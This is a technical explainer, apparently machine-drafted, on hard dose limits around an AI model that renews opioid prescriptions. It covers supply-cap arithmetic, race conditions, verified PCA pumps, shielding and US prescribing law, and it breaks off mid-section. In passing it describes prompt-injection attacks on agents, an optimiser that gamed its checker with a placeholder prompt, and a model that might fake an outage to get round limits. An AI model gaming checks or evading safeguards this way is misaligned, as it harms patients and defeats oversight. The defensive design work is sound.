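To apply the dose ceiling, the code calculates the largest single dose and the largest daily dose that the directions allow. "One or two tablets every four to six hours as needed" permits 12 tablets a day. Software that used only the smaller number and the longer gap would count four.

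**Quantity.** The code limits the number of tablets and the days of supply, and checks that the two agree. If an order for 60 tablets at two a day is entered as a seven-day supply, one of its fields is wrong.

**Interval.** The code calculates the time since the last supply from its own record and clock.

**Cumulative total.** The code adds the new order to everything the patient has received over a set period, including other opioids.

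Where a rule requires a clinician's approval, the clinician's digital signature should cover every field of the order. If the model changes the strength afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A matching signature can prove that a clinician signed this exact order, though the clinician may have signed it without reading it.

### The most that the rules can let through

A quantity cap and a minimum interval together limit the supply over time. Suppose that each order contains at most q tablets, and that consecutive orders are at least τ days apart. If n orders fall within a period of T days, there are n − 1 gaps between them, so

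(n − 1) × τ ≤ T

and therefore n is at most ⌊T/τ⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The total supply is at most

q × (⌊T/τ⌋ + 1)

With 28 tablets every 7 days, the most a patient can receive over 28 days is

28 × (⌊28/7⌋ + 1) = 28 × 5 = 140 tablets

Four weeks at four tablets a day requires only 112 tablets. The extra 28 come from counting the orders on both day 0 and day 28, and would disappear if the period ended just before the day 28 order. A regulator who reads "28 tablets a week" as "112 in four weeks" would undercount by one order.

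The formula does not include the model's error rate. Even if every request were for the maximum and requests came as often as possible, the total would be 140 tablets.

However, small exceptions add up. If the code allows each weekly order one day early, so that patients don't run out, they can order every six days. Over 364 days, the maximum number of orders rises from 53 to 61, and the maximum supply from 1,484 tablets to 1,708. A patient who always ordered early would collect 224 extra tablets, even though every order complied with the rule. A separate cumulative limit would prevent this.

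The formula also applies to one identity. Someone with k unlinked identities can receive

k × q × (⌊T/τ⌋ + 1)

so three accounts raise 140 tablets to 420. Separate allowances for separate drugs have the same effect. A patient who can get 140 tablets of oxycodone and 140 of hydrocodone has two full allowances, unless the code adds the drugs together in MME.

### One shared record of supply

A cumulative limit needs one record that covers every source the patient can get the drug from. If three telehealth companies each keep their own record and each allow 112 tablets a month, a patient can collect 336 a month while all three companies correctly report that they kept to the limit. Checking the state's prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) would reveal the overlap.

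The period over which the limit applies also matters. A limit of 112 tablets per calendar month, with no minimum interval, would allow 112 on 31 January and another 112 on 1 February. A rolling limit avoids this by adding up the supply over the 28 days before each new order.

Even a shared record can fail when two requests arrive together. Suppose a patient has 28 tablets left in the allowance and requests all 28 from two browser windows at once. Each copy of the code reads a balance of 28 and approves the order, so the patient receives 56 tablets. Ten simultaneous requests could produce 280. The interval check fails in the same way, because each copy finds that the last order was a week ago.

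To prevent this, the database reads the balance, compares it with the order and subtracts the quantity in one step that no other request can interrupt. Programmers call this an atomic transaction. The second request then fails because the balance is already zero.

The code must make this deduction before it contacts the pharmacy. If the pharmacy declines the order, the code can restore the allowance. If the connection drops before a reply arrives, the pharmacy may or may not have received the order, so the code should leave the deduction in place. It can then resend the order under the same number, which lets the pharmacy recognise and ignore a duplicate.

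A dose limit is harder to enforce across separate companies because a PDMP shows a supply only after a pharmacy has dispensed it. Two companies that check it at the same moment may both find an unused allowance and both approve an order. To prevent that, they would need a shared service that can reserve part of an allowance before a pharmacy dispenses the drug.

### One order through every check

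Suppose a patient has taken extended-release oxycodone, 10 mg every 12 hours, for several months and last received 60 tablets 30 days ago. A clinician signs a renewal on the same terms. The model then changes the strength to 30 mg, perhaps because it misread an old hospital letter, and submits the order. The limits below illustrate the method and are not clinical advice.

| Check | Rule in this example | Result for the 30 mg order |
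|---|---|---|
| Permitted drug | Extended-release oxycodone is on the list for signed renewals | Pass |
| Verified patient | The patient matches the verified login | Pass |
| Unit and route | Milligrams, by mouth | Pass |
| Dose ceiling | No higher than the last signed dose, 10 mg every 12 hours | Fail: the dose is three times as high |
| Quantity | At most 60 tablets and 30 days | Pass: 60 tablets last 30 days |
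| Interval | At least 28 days since the last supply | Pass: 30 days |
| Cumulative total | At most 900 MME in any 28 days | Fail: 60 × 30 × 1.5 = 2,700 MME |
| Human signature | The signature matches every field | Fail: the clinician signed for 10 mg |

The original 10 mg order would pass all eight checks. The 30 mg order fails three, and one failure is enough to block it. Running the remaining checks is still useful because the full list of failures shows the pharmacist that only the strength has changed.

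Less carefully designed rules would have let the order through. The order is for 30 mg a dose and 60 mg a day, so it would pass a ceiling set at the OxyContin label's tolerance thresholds of 40 mg a dose and 80 mg a day. It would also pass a daily cap of 90 MME, because it comes to exactly 90. A cumulative limit based on tablet count would allow it too, because the count is the usual 60. If the model had changed the strength before the clinician signed, and the clinician had missed the change, the signature would also match the order. The patient's daily dose would then have tripled without any check malfunctioning.

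The rule that works here compares the order with the patient's own last signed dose. It also prevents the model from labeling a dose increase as a renewal. If the doctor wants 30 mg, they can enter a new order directly, and the code then caps later renewals at that dose.

### Rejecting an order or reducing it to the limit

When an order exceeds a limit, the code could either reject it or reduce it to the limit. Engineers often choose to reduce it. Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, divides a limited amount of radio power among eight channels. A language model sets each channel's priority and the total power budget, and the code keeps that budget within a fixed range. Separate code calculates the power for each channel. If the total is 50 units and the budget is 40, the code scales every channel down to 80% of its power. The model cannot exceed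 the budget whatever it writes, and a bad choice loses only some transmission capacity.

Reducing a drug dose in this way is dangerous because an order far above the limit is probably a mistake, and the limit is not the correct dose. Suppose the model writes 100 mg for a patient who takes 10 mg, and the code has a general ceiling of 40 mg. Reducing the order to the ceiling would give the patient 40 mg, four times the intended dose. It would also turn an obvious error into an ordinary-looking prescription that a pharmacist might not question, whereas rejecting the order keeps the error visible.

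In the 30 mg example, reducing the order to the ceiling would happen to restore the correct dose, because the ceiling is the patient's last dose. But nobody would find out why the model had changed the dose, and the same misreading could affect other patients.

The case for reducing an order is stronger when only the quantity is too high. If a patient requests 30 days of the usual dose and the cap is seven days, a seven-day supply prevents withdrawal while a human reviews the rest. Since the quantity has changed, a clinician should sign the smaller order.

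A system designed to reject excessive doses can also end up reducing them by accident. If the code replies "maximum 40 mg" and lets the model try again, the model may request 40 mg. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on systems that automatically rewrite AI prompts for contract review and other work. Code checks each proposed change and tells the model exactly why it was rejected, and the system abandons the change after three failed attempts. Wahi warns that such a loop can teach the model to satisfy the checker without doing the task well. A prescribing system could send the detailed reason to a pharmacist and tell the model only that the order needs review. This is slower, and pharmacists would have to spend time on some harmless formatting errors.

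### When a data source is down

The usual rule in computer security is to deny access unless something specifically permits it. *Protection of Information* lists this principle as "fail-safe defaults". For an AI prescriber, it means the code sends no controlled-drug prescription if it cannot complete a check.

The code can sometimes use a stored copy of the data. Yesterday's approved formulary may be safe to use for a few hours because formularies change slowly, but yesterday's supply record is not safe because the patient may have used the remaining allowance this morning. In Wadayama's radio system, the separate code keeps using the last valid settings when the language model fails. That is reasonable for radio power, but reusing an old supply record could release the same allowance twice.

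A database outage can also look like a normal answer, because the code may receive an empty list both when the patient has no earlier prescriptions and when the search fails. Software that treats every empty list as no earlier prescriptions would give the patient a full allowance whenever the database went down.

Wahi describes a similar fault. One model rated software from 1 to 5, and another rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to those of human experts. The second model replaced the instructions with a meaningless placeholder. The rating model then produced text that the system could not read, and the system silently recorded a 3 every time. The experts' scores happened to lie near the middle, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions. Each component had worked as its designers specified. A dose checker needs a separate result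 for "unknown", and that result must block the order.

Blocking every order can also harm patients, because someone who has taken opioids for years may go into withdrawal if the database is down all weekend. The hospital therefore needs a procedure that staff can follow without the database. For example, a pharmacist could telephone the previous pharmacy, and a doctor could sign for two or three days' supply. Staff must then add that supply to the record when the database returns, or the code will allow the same amount again. The model should have no access to this procedure, because it could otherwise report an outage to get round the limit.

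### Measured results from rule-based checks on AI agents

Researchers have built general versions of this layer and measured how well they work, though on computer tasks and robots rather than prescriptions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each of which names an event, a condition and a response. One example rule pauses a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member. Responses include stopping the agent, asking a human, taking a preset action or telling the model to examine its own plan. Self-examination would not be a hard limit on an opioid dose, because it returns the decision to the model.

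*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and fields of every tool call, a structured request from the model to other software. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. A rule can compare numbers, so it could permit an order only if the dose is at most 10 mg. The main tests used instructions hidden in emails and web pages to try to make the agent do something harmful.

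| Test | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec: hazardous robot tasks completed, by type of hazard | 0% to 78.57% | 0% |
| AgentSpec: safe robot tasks completed | 58.62% | 54.26% |
| Progent: successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent: successful attacks on the ASB benchmark | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Checking an AgentSpec rule's conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took between 10 and 25 seconds to run. The larger drawback was that the robot agent completed 4.36 percentage points fewer safe tasks, a loss of about one in 13 of those it would otherwise have finished. Wang and colleagues also wrote the rules from descriptions of the benchmark's own hazards, so the zeros do not measure how well the rules would work against a danger that nobody had described.

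Rules written by a language model were weaker. OpenAI's o1 model wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87.26% of risky computer code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some of its rules covered only the files named in the examples. Another banned the robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant. An opioid rule could also be too narrow, missing an unfamiliar brand name, or too broad, blocking every patient who mentions addiction.

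Progent also uses a language model to write rules, but it checks changes to them before they take effect. The model drafts a policy from the user's task and revises it as the agent learns more. A logic program tests whether each revision would allow any new action. Revisions that only remove permissions are applied automatically, while those that add permissions need approval. In the AgentDojo test, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

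The main results in the table come from a lenient setting in which Progent automatically approved every expansion. When a human reviewed the policies, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell to 0%. Attacks on ASB usually succeeded because the malicious tools had names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand reduced the success rate on ASB to 0% as well.

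In Progent's tests, the user is honest and the danger comes from outside material. A prescribing system cannot rely on the user being honest, because the person typing may be seeking extra tablets. If the model drafts a policy from that person's request, the policy could permit the order it should block. Progent also lets an organisation write fixed rules in advance that override anything the model drafts for a particular task. Opioid limits belong among these fixed rules.

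### What the guarantee leaves out

The code can apply a rule correctly to false information. If a patient uses a relative's identity, or collects tablets every month and sells them, the record can show a tolerance the patient does not have. Anderson made the same reservation in 1972 about the reference monitor, which depends on the system having correctly identified every user and on other measures to protect the equipment and communication lines.

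The rule itself may be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, which people write by hand and often get wrong. If someone enters a ceiling of 100 mg where the pharmacists intended 10 mg, the code will enforce 100 mg for every patient. A second person should check each change to the limits, and staff should run old orders through the new rules to see which results change.

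An order within every limit can also cause harm, for example if the patient has lost tolerance since the last supply or takes a permitted supply of 60 tablets all at once. A smaller opioid cap reduces the possible harm, but a cap low enough to eliminate it would be too low to be useful. Progent similarly does not defend against an attacker who steers the agent towards a bad choice among permitted actions.

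The code checks only orders, so it can't control what the model tells the patient. If the model advises someone to take three of the tablets they already have at home, there is no order to block. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that affect only an agent's written answers. A prescribing system could restrict dose advice to the directions on the signed order by having the code insert fixed text, but the patient may still ask another chatbot.

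All of these limits are upper limits, so a system that never sent an order would satisfy every one of them, and its patients would go without pain relief or buprenorphine. The code can stop a prescription, but it cannot make a doctor answer the referral that follows. If the answer takes days, staff may look for shortcuts, such as lending each other passwords. *Protection of Information* warns that people will find a way around a protection that is too inconvenient. A hospital could set a deadline for answering each blocked order and keep enough staff on duty to meet it.

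## Formal verification of dosing machines

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that every possible behaviour of a modelled system meets a stated property. For a dosing machine, the proof can cover every sequence of button presses, including those that no tester tried. The model is a simplified description of the machine, so the proof applies to the real machine only if that description is accurate. Researchers have used the method on opioid pumps, which are simple enough to model and dangerous enough to justify the work.

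### A pump with two dose limits

A PCA pump can deliver doses that the patient requests, called boluses, and a slow background infusion, called the basal rate. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024) takes its requirements from the Open PCA Pump, a design that anyone can download, and describes a third kind of delivery, a bolus that a clinician requests.

Suppose a pump has no background infusion and gives 1 mg of morphine per press, with a lockout interval of 8 minutes and a limit of 20 mg in 4 hours. The lockout alone would allow about 30 doses, or 30 mg, in 4 hours (240 ÷ 8 = 30), but the 4-hour limit stops the supply after 20 doses. A patient who presses as often as the pump allows gets the 20th dose 152 minutes after the first (19 intervals of 8 minutes). The pump then gives nothing for 88 minutes, until the first dose is 4 hours old.

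The pump gives a dose only if it has given at most 19 mg in the previous 4 hours, so the total after any dose is at most 20 mg. Between doses the total can only fall, as old doses drop out of the 4-hour period. This proves that the total never exceeds 20 mg, however often the patient presses the button.

A small change to the pump would break this proof. If the counter returned to zero at noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., the patient could take 20 doses between 1:20 and 3:52 p.m. and another 20 between 4:00 and 6:32 p.m., a total of 40 mg in just over five hours. The most the patient could get in any 4 hours would be 30 mg, the same as with no 4-hour limit. A pump that lost its count when a nurse changed the battery would have a similar fault.

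A background infusion can take the total dose over the limit even if the pump checks every bolus. *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2007) includes a rule that allows a bolus only if the lockout has passed and the bolus would not take the total infused volume above the maximum. If the example pump also infused 1 mg an hour, this rule would allow 17 rapid presses and block the 18th. But the infusion would continue, and over the 4 hours the patient would receive 17 + 4 = 21 mg. The pump would need a second rule that stops the infusion at the limit.

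Engineers use a program called a model checker to find such faults. They describe the pump as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. In Arney and colleagues' model, the user interface can be stopped, started, giving a bolus or waiting, and a button press produces a bolus only from the started state. The checker explores every combination of states that the pump can reach and, if a property fails, lists the events that led to the failure.

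### From the model to a real pump

The FDA received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, and there were 87 recalls, according to Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. FDA researchers and the University of Pennsylvania published a hazard analysis, a list of safety requirements and a reference model for a Generic Patient-Controlled Analgesia (GPCA) pump. Manufacturers could use these as guidance.

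In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) developed this model into a working pump. They translated the model, which had more than 50 states and 100 transitions between them, by hand for UPPAAL, a model checker that can handle time, and wrote the requirements as logical formulas. One requirement forbids normal bolus doses while the pump is sounding an alarm. Another has the pump raise an alarm and prompt for new settings if the programmed dose exceeds a limit in its drug library.

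A second tool then generated code from the verified model. The researchers wrote more code by hand to connect it to the pump's hardware, and compared how the pump and the model behaved on the same inputs. The code worked correctly in these experiments. The evidence for the real pump therefore combines proof and testing, because nobody proved that the handwritten code or the motor matched the model.

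The proof also left out most of the safety requirements. Lee and colleagues report that only 20 of the 97 GPCA requirements were precise enough, and close enough to the model's level of detail, for the checker to use. One of the others is that uneven flow at low rates "should be minimal", with no definition of a low rate or an acceptable amount of unevenness. Another concerns whether the motor finishes its current stroke when a fault stops the pump, but the model doesn't represent strokes. Engineers have to handle these requirements by testing, reviewing the design or adding detail. A hospital that buys "formally verified" software should ask which requirements the manufacturer proved it meets.

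Writing requirements as formulas can reveal errors in the requirements themselves. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports a check of whether any program could meet the requirements for each of a GPCA controller's six components under all permitted inputs. Five passed, but the sixth, which controls the infusion, had a subtly incorrect requirement. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) describes a separate check that found properties the GPCA design model did not satisfy. The engineers also found that their handwritten checks tended to become outdated when they updated the requirements, which changed the verification results. A pharmacy would have the same problem if it revised its opioid limits but kept relying on a proof based on the old ones.

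Even a perfect proof of the software would not prevent an overdose caused by the wrong drug concentration. Suppose the example pump is programmed for 1 mg of morphine per millilitre and a nurse loads a bag with 5 mg per millilitre. Each press then delivers 5 mg, and the patient can receive 100 mg in 152 minutes. Because the pump measures volume, it records only 20 mg, which is within both limits. Feng, King and colleagues (2014), in *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems*, list three other ways a patient can get an overdose from a pump with working limits: someone programs it wrongly, a caregiver overestimates the patient's maximum dose, or someone other than the patient presses the button.

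Better screens and keys might prevent some errors in programming pumps. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) aims to verify the interface of the T34, a widely used portable syringe pump, because small displays and limited keys contribute to design errors. A verified interface can guarantee that the screen shows the rate the pump will use, but the nurse may still enter a rate from the wrong prescription.

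### Stopping the pump when oxygen falls

Monitoring the patient as well as the dose can help guard against programming errors. A pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger, measures heart rate and blood oxygen saturation. Arney, Pajic, Lee and colleagues designed a controller that reads the oximeter and stops the PCA pump when the readings suggest that breathing is failing. Because the controller reacts to the patient's condition whatever the cause, it can detect an overdose from a wrong concentration or from a relative pressing the button.

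The design divides the patient's possible readings into safe, alarming and critical regions. The controller stops the pump when the patient enters the alarming region, and the system must prevent the patient from ever reaching the critical one. Mangharam and Pappas (2012), in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, give the property in UPPAAL's notation:

A[] (samplebuffer >= critical)

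"A[]" means "in every state of every possible run", and "samplebuffer" holds the oxygen reading. They also checked that the pump stops whenever the reading enters the alarming region.

To prove the main property, the researchers needed a model of the patient. In *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*, Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2012) combined a detailed simulation with model checking. In the simulation, the drug moves between three compartments representing parts of the body, and its concentration affects oxygen saturation. Lee and colleagues explain that the model uses parameter ranges to account for differences between patients and assumes a linear relation between drug concentration and vital signs.

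The proof then becomes a question of timing. Mangharam and Pappas describe oxygen saturation during an overdose as a curve that falls towards a floor:

SpO₂(t) = C + A × e^(−αt)

Here C is the floor, A sets the starting height and α sets how quickly oxygen falls. If H₁ is the saturation at which the alarming region begins and H₂ the saturation at which the critical region begins, the time between them is

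t_crit = (1/α) × ln[(H₁ − C) / (H₂ − C)]

The pump must stop within this time. Their slides give worst-case delays for each part of the system:

- 1 second for the oximeter
- 0.5 seconds for the network
- 0.2 seconds for the controller
- 0.1 seconds for the pump to process the command
- 2 seconds for the pump to stop

The total is 3.8 seconds. Suppose that the floor is 70%, the alarming region begins at 90% and the critical region begins at 85%. With α = 0.01 per second, t_crit is 100 × ln(20/15), or about 29 seconds, which is ample time for the pump to stop. If a patient's oxygen fell ten times as fast, t_crit would be 2.9 seconds and the pump would stop too late. Lee and colleagues therefore use the shortest t_crit for any combination of parameters in the model. The guarantee covers all patients whose parameters fall within the model's ranges, but only those patients.

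The straight-line relation is a more serious weakness because it includes no delay between the drug's concentration and its effect. Breathing can get worse as the body absorbs a dose that the pump has already given. If the patient pressed the button a minute before the alarm, stopping the pump in 3.8 seconds would not remove that dose. The alarming region would have to begin early enough to leave room for the whole last bolus, but a boundary set too early would interrupt pain relief for patients who were breathing normally. Lee and colleagues left the exact boundaries of the regions outside their study.

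### Lost messages

The timing argument also assumes that the stop command arrives. If the network drops a single "stop" message, a pump that waits for it keeps infusing. *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems* tested a simple controller from earlier work, found that it did not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures, and introduced a more complex controller that did.

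Mangharam and Pappas make the pump stop by default. The controller sends it time-limited permission to run, which Feng and colleagues call a "ticket". If the network fails, the pump stops giving the opioid when the ticket expires instead of continuing to run.

A ticket's duration must balance pain relief against risk. With the example pump, a 16-minute ticket would allow up to three more doses after the connection failed, at 0, 8 and 16 minutes. A shorter ticket would allow fewer, but brief network faults would interrupt treatment more often. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a related design in which the controller sends each device a list of commands. If no new list arrives, the device finishes the old one and then enters a fail-safe mode.

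*Dependability enhancing mechanisms* also points out that the original version of this design had to trust the controller. An AI model would not deserve that trust, because it could keep renewing a ticket while the patient's breathing slowed. The pump's own lockout and 4-hour limit must therefore stay in force. Feng and colleagues argue that if the pump handles tickets correctly, a wrong ticket can stop the infusion but cannot start one, or raise its rate, beyond what the pump would have done alone. The patient is then no worse off than with an ordinary PCA pump.

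That comparison holds only if nurses behave as they did before. Feng and colleagues warn that staff may check the patient less often, or treat more aggressively, because they expect the system to correct itself. They propose training and a reliable alarm for system failures, neither of which UPPAAL can verify.

The oximeter's reading can also be late or wrong. Lee and colleagues note that oxygen saturation may fall only after the patient has come to harm. Capnography, which measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, can detect the problem much sooner but costs more and is more invasive. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* adds that calibration errors in pulse oximeters can hide low oxygen in patients with darker skin. The property in UPPAAL concerns the reading, so it could still hold for a patient in danger whose reading is 90% but whose true saturation is 82%. To allow for this,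 a proof would have to subtract the sensor's largest error from every reading.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The interlock can only stop the pump. If an AI model continuously adjusted an infusion, designers would need a way to use its decisions while they were safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha described one in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha's Simplex architecture combines two controllers so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw 2008).

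The University of Illinois slide set *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on slides by Sha, describes a system with two controllers. The complex controller performs better and normally runs the system. A safety check monitors its output and switches to a simple, highly reliable controller if necessary. Engineers have to verify only the check, the switch and the simple controller.

In Sha's example, a fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. According to Foo, Sha argued in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* that such a system is reliable because it has a simple core that can perform the critical functions, and that merely building several different versions can improve or reduce reliability.

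A dose is harder to check than a sorted list, because no quick test shows that it is right. A check can only show that the simple controller could still keep the patient safe after the dose. Suppose an AI sets the infusion rate every five minutes, and the pump can deliver at most 2 mg in that time. If the limit is 20 mg in 4 hours, the switch must hand control to the simple controller once the total exceeds 18 mg, because the AI's next decision could push the total over the limit.

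For a PCA patient, the simple controller could stop the infusion. Lee and colleagues consider this safe for a reasonable time, although the patient may be in more pain. But for someone who has taken opioids for years, a long interruption could cause withdrawal. The simple controller might have to maintain a low, verified background dose, and the switch would need to allow for that dose too.

### Shielding a learned policy

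Shielding keeps the untrusted controller in charge but blocks its unsafe actions. Researchers developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) sets out the method and describes two places to put the shield. It can come before the learning program and offer it only safe actions, or come after the program and replace only its unsafe actions.

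For an opioid infusion, a shield placed before the model might offer it rates of 0, 1 or 2 mg an hour and leave out 3. A shield placed after the model would replace a request for 3 mg an hour with a safe rate. Replacing a prescription this way can hide a serious error, just as an enforcement layer for software orders can hide one by cutting a dose to the limit. The danger is smaller with a pump that changes its rate every few minutes, because the shield can replace an unsafe rate with zero and alert a nurse before the next decision.

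A shield needs a model that predicts which actions can lead to harm. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action, and that the designers have a simplified model of it. For an opioid patient, the state would have to include tolerance. Otherwise the shield would treat two patients with the same oxygen reading and the same infusion alike, even though they could respond very differently.

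*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) extends the method to programs that cannot observe their whole environment. In its main tests, only the shielded programs never violated the safety specification. The researchers also trained a program with a shield and then gradually removed it. The program performed nearly as well as one that kept its shield. A developer would still need the shield to guarantee that the program avoids a rare fatal action, because performance measures how well the program does its task.

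Shielding software is getting easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that creates the model automatically and calculates the shield once, before training starts. The user chooses a risk threshold and does not have to write or inspect the model. This works because the paper's examples are small grid worlds, where a program must avoid lava or an opponent and the tool can read the exact rules. Nobody has exact rules for a patient, so in medicine someone must inspect the model and decide what probability of respiratory failure is acceptable.

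Mangharam and Pappas programmed five hospital guidelines for insulin in intensive care as rule-based controllers and ran them on 30 virtual patients with diabetes. Some patients had dangerously low glucose or serious swings because the fixed rules could not adapt to people who were unusually sensitive or resistant to insulin. A shield built around an average patient would have the same weakness. The researchers suggested grouping patients by sensitivity and verifying the controller for each group. But the controller would first have to work out a new patient's group without giving a dangerous dose, and with opioids, a test dose to measure tolerance could stop the patient's breathing.

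Some engineering safeguards help even without a full patient model. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* reviews machines that adjust drugs for low blood pressure. It recommends consistent units, synchronised clocks, acknowledgement of every message and safe behaviour when a component becomes unavailable. It also describes designs in which a clinician confirms the machine's proposals, a step that reduces the risks of automation.

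### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin systems already let software set drug doses outside hospital. A glucose sensor under the skin sends readings to an algorithm, which calculates the insulin dose and controls the pump that delivers it. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) reports that Tandem's Control-IQ was the first dosing algorithm the FDA authorised for use with other compatible diabetes devices.

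US regulation treats the algorithm and the pump as separate devices. The FDA's order for Control-IQ created a class for the algorithm, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller", which calculates doses from glucose and other inputs and commands a connected pump. The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers the pump. The definition in Innolitics' *QFG · Alternate Controller Enabled Insulin Infusion Pump* requires such a pump to communicate reliably and securely with outside controllers to receive, execute and confirm their commands.

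Innolitics' *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* reproduces rules that let the controller take glucose readings only from a cleared type of sensor and command only a cleared type of pump, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. The controller must also record when it gains or loses a connection. These rules address some of the assumptions in the oximeter proofs, because the FDA has examined the sensor and the pump before an algorithm relies on them.

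The two devices can still share hardware. The FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm as a controller even though it runs on the pump. The user can switch to a manual mode that disables the algorithm. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) for Medtronic's predictive low-glucose software describes a product that has no user interface of its own and depends on a compatible pump or a phone app for its settings and alarms. Separate clearance makes it easier to assess and replace one part, but it does not guarantee that one part will keep working if the other fails.

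Correct communication between a pump and its controller does not set an external limit on dose. A pump could receive a command for ten times the right dose, execute it and confirm it without any communication error. An opioid pump under AI control would also need its own dose ceiling, which it enforced on every command and the controller could not change. Engineers could then verify that ceiling once and update the AI without repeating the proof.

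Insulin is in one way harder to automate than an opioid. Lee and colleagues point out that stopping an insulin pump is not a safe default, because high glucose is also harmful, whereas a PCA pump can stop for a while. But insulin has a better sensor, which measures the glucose that the drug is meant to control, although Lee and colleagues put its error at up to 15%. Oxygen saturation is only a late sign of an opioid's effect on breathing, and it does not measure pain.

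An AI that renews oxycodone tablets has even less information, because it usually has no continuous reading from the patient. It also cannot stop a tablet already swallowed. A proof of its software could still show that the pharmacy dispenses no more than a certain number of tablets a month. A proof that the patient keeps breathing would need a sensor on the patient at home and someone close enough to respond to its alarm.

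## Legal and insurance limits on controlled prescriptions

US law already restricts how clinicians prescribe controlled drugs. A doctor cannot authorise a refill of oxycodone or sign an electronic prescription for it with a password alone. Pharmacists, insurers, wholesalers and the DEA apply further limits. All of these limits would apply to prescriptions drafted by an AI, as long as the AI could not also act for the people who enforce them. But few of them cap the dose, and patients can avoid some of them by paying cash or changing pharmacy.

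### Refills and the 90-day rule

Section 1306.12 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR), reproduced in LegalFix's *Refilling prescriptions; issuance of multiple prescriptions*, prohibits refills of any Schedule II prescription. A patient on oxycodone therefore needs a new prescription for each supply. For drugs in Schedules III and IV, a pharmacist may refill a prescription up to five times within six months if the prescriber allows it.

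A practitioner may write several Schedule II prescriptions at once, for a total of up to 90 days' supply, and must write on each later one the earliest date it can be filled. *Issuance of Multiple Prescriptions for Schedule II Controlled Substances*, an archived set of DEA answers, gives three 30-day prescriptions and nine 10-day prescriptions as examples.

Because of the ban on refilling Schedule II drugs, "renewing" oxycodone legally means prescribing it again. An AI allowed only to authorise refills could not lawfully supply any Schedule II drug.

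Nobody at the clinic or the pharmacy may override the ban, so it is a hard limit, but it doesn't restrict the dose. A 90-day supply of extended-release oxycodone, at one tablet every 12 hours, is 180 tablets, and it complies whether the tablets are 10 mg (2,700 MME in total) or 80 mg (21,600 MME). Federal law sets no general maximum quantity for a single Schedule II prescription, although many states and insurers do. Two doctors could also each prescribe a 90-day supply for the same patient, because the rule does not require anyone to compare their prescriptions.

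In an emergency, a pharmacist may dispense a Schedule II drug after a telephone call from the practitioner, who must send a written prescription within seven days. A pharmacist who does not know the caller must make a reasonable effort to confirm that the call came from a registered practitioner. A hospital that let an AI make telephone calls in a convincing human voice would have to block it from phoning in these prescriptions as well as from sending them electronically.

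### Legitimate purpose and the pharmacist's own responsibility

Under 21 CFR 1306.04 (eCFR, *Purpose of issue of prescription*), a prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if an "individual practitioner" issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. DEA rules define an individual practitioner as a doctor, dentist, vet or other individual legally permitted to dispense controlled drugs, a definition that is hard to apply to software.

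The same section gives the pharmacist who fills the prescription a "corresponding responsibility". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription can face the same penalties as the person who wrote it. The pharmacist may therefore refuse a doctor's signed order, and the doctor cannot compel them to fill it. The refusal is a hard limit at that pharmacy, but another pharmacist may see less of the patient's history and decide differently.

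It is unclear how this responsibility works when an AI makes the decision. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, asks whether pharmacies will be able to tell that an AI issued a renewal. A pharmacist who thinks a doctor recently reviewed the patient may accept an unusual dose they would otherwise question. A field on the prescription could identify the AI and any human who reviewed its decision.

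A prescriber can also sign orders without properly reviewing them. In September 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a compounding pharmacy, which makes customised versions of drugs. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that many of the pharmacy's orders used identical wording to explain why the patient needed a customised drug. The FDA objected that choosing such statements from a menu on a technology platform could undermine the prescriber's individual judgement. The letter concerns a different law and does not involve controlled drugs, but a doctor who signed hundreds of AI-drafted opioid orders with the same justification would invite a similar objection about medical purpose.

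### What software may prepare and who must sign

The DEA's rules for electronic prescriptions, 21 CFR Part 1311, separate preparing an order from signing it. The process runs as follows:

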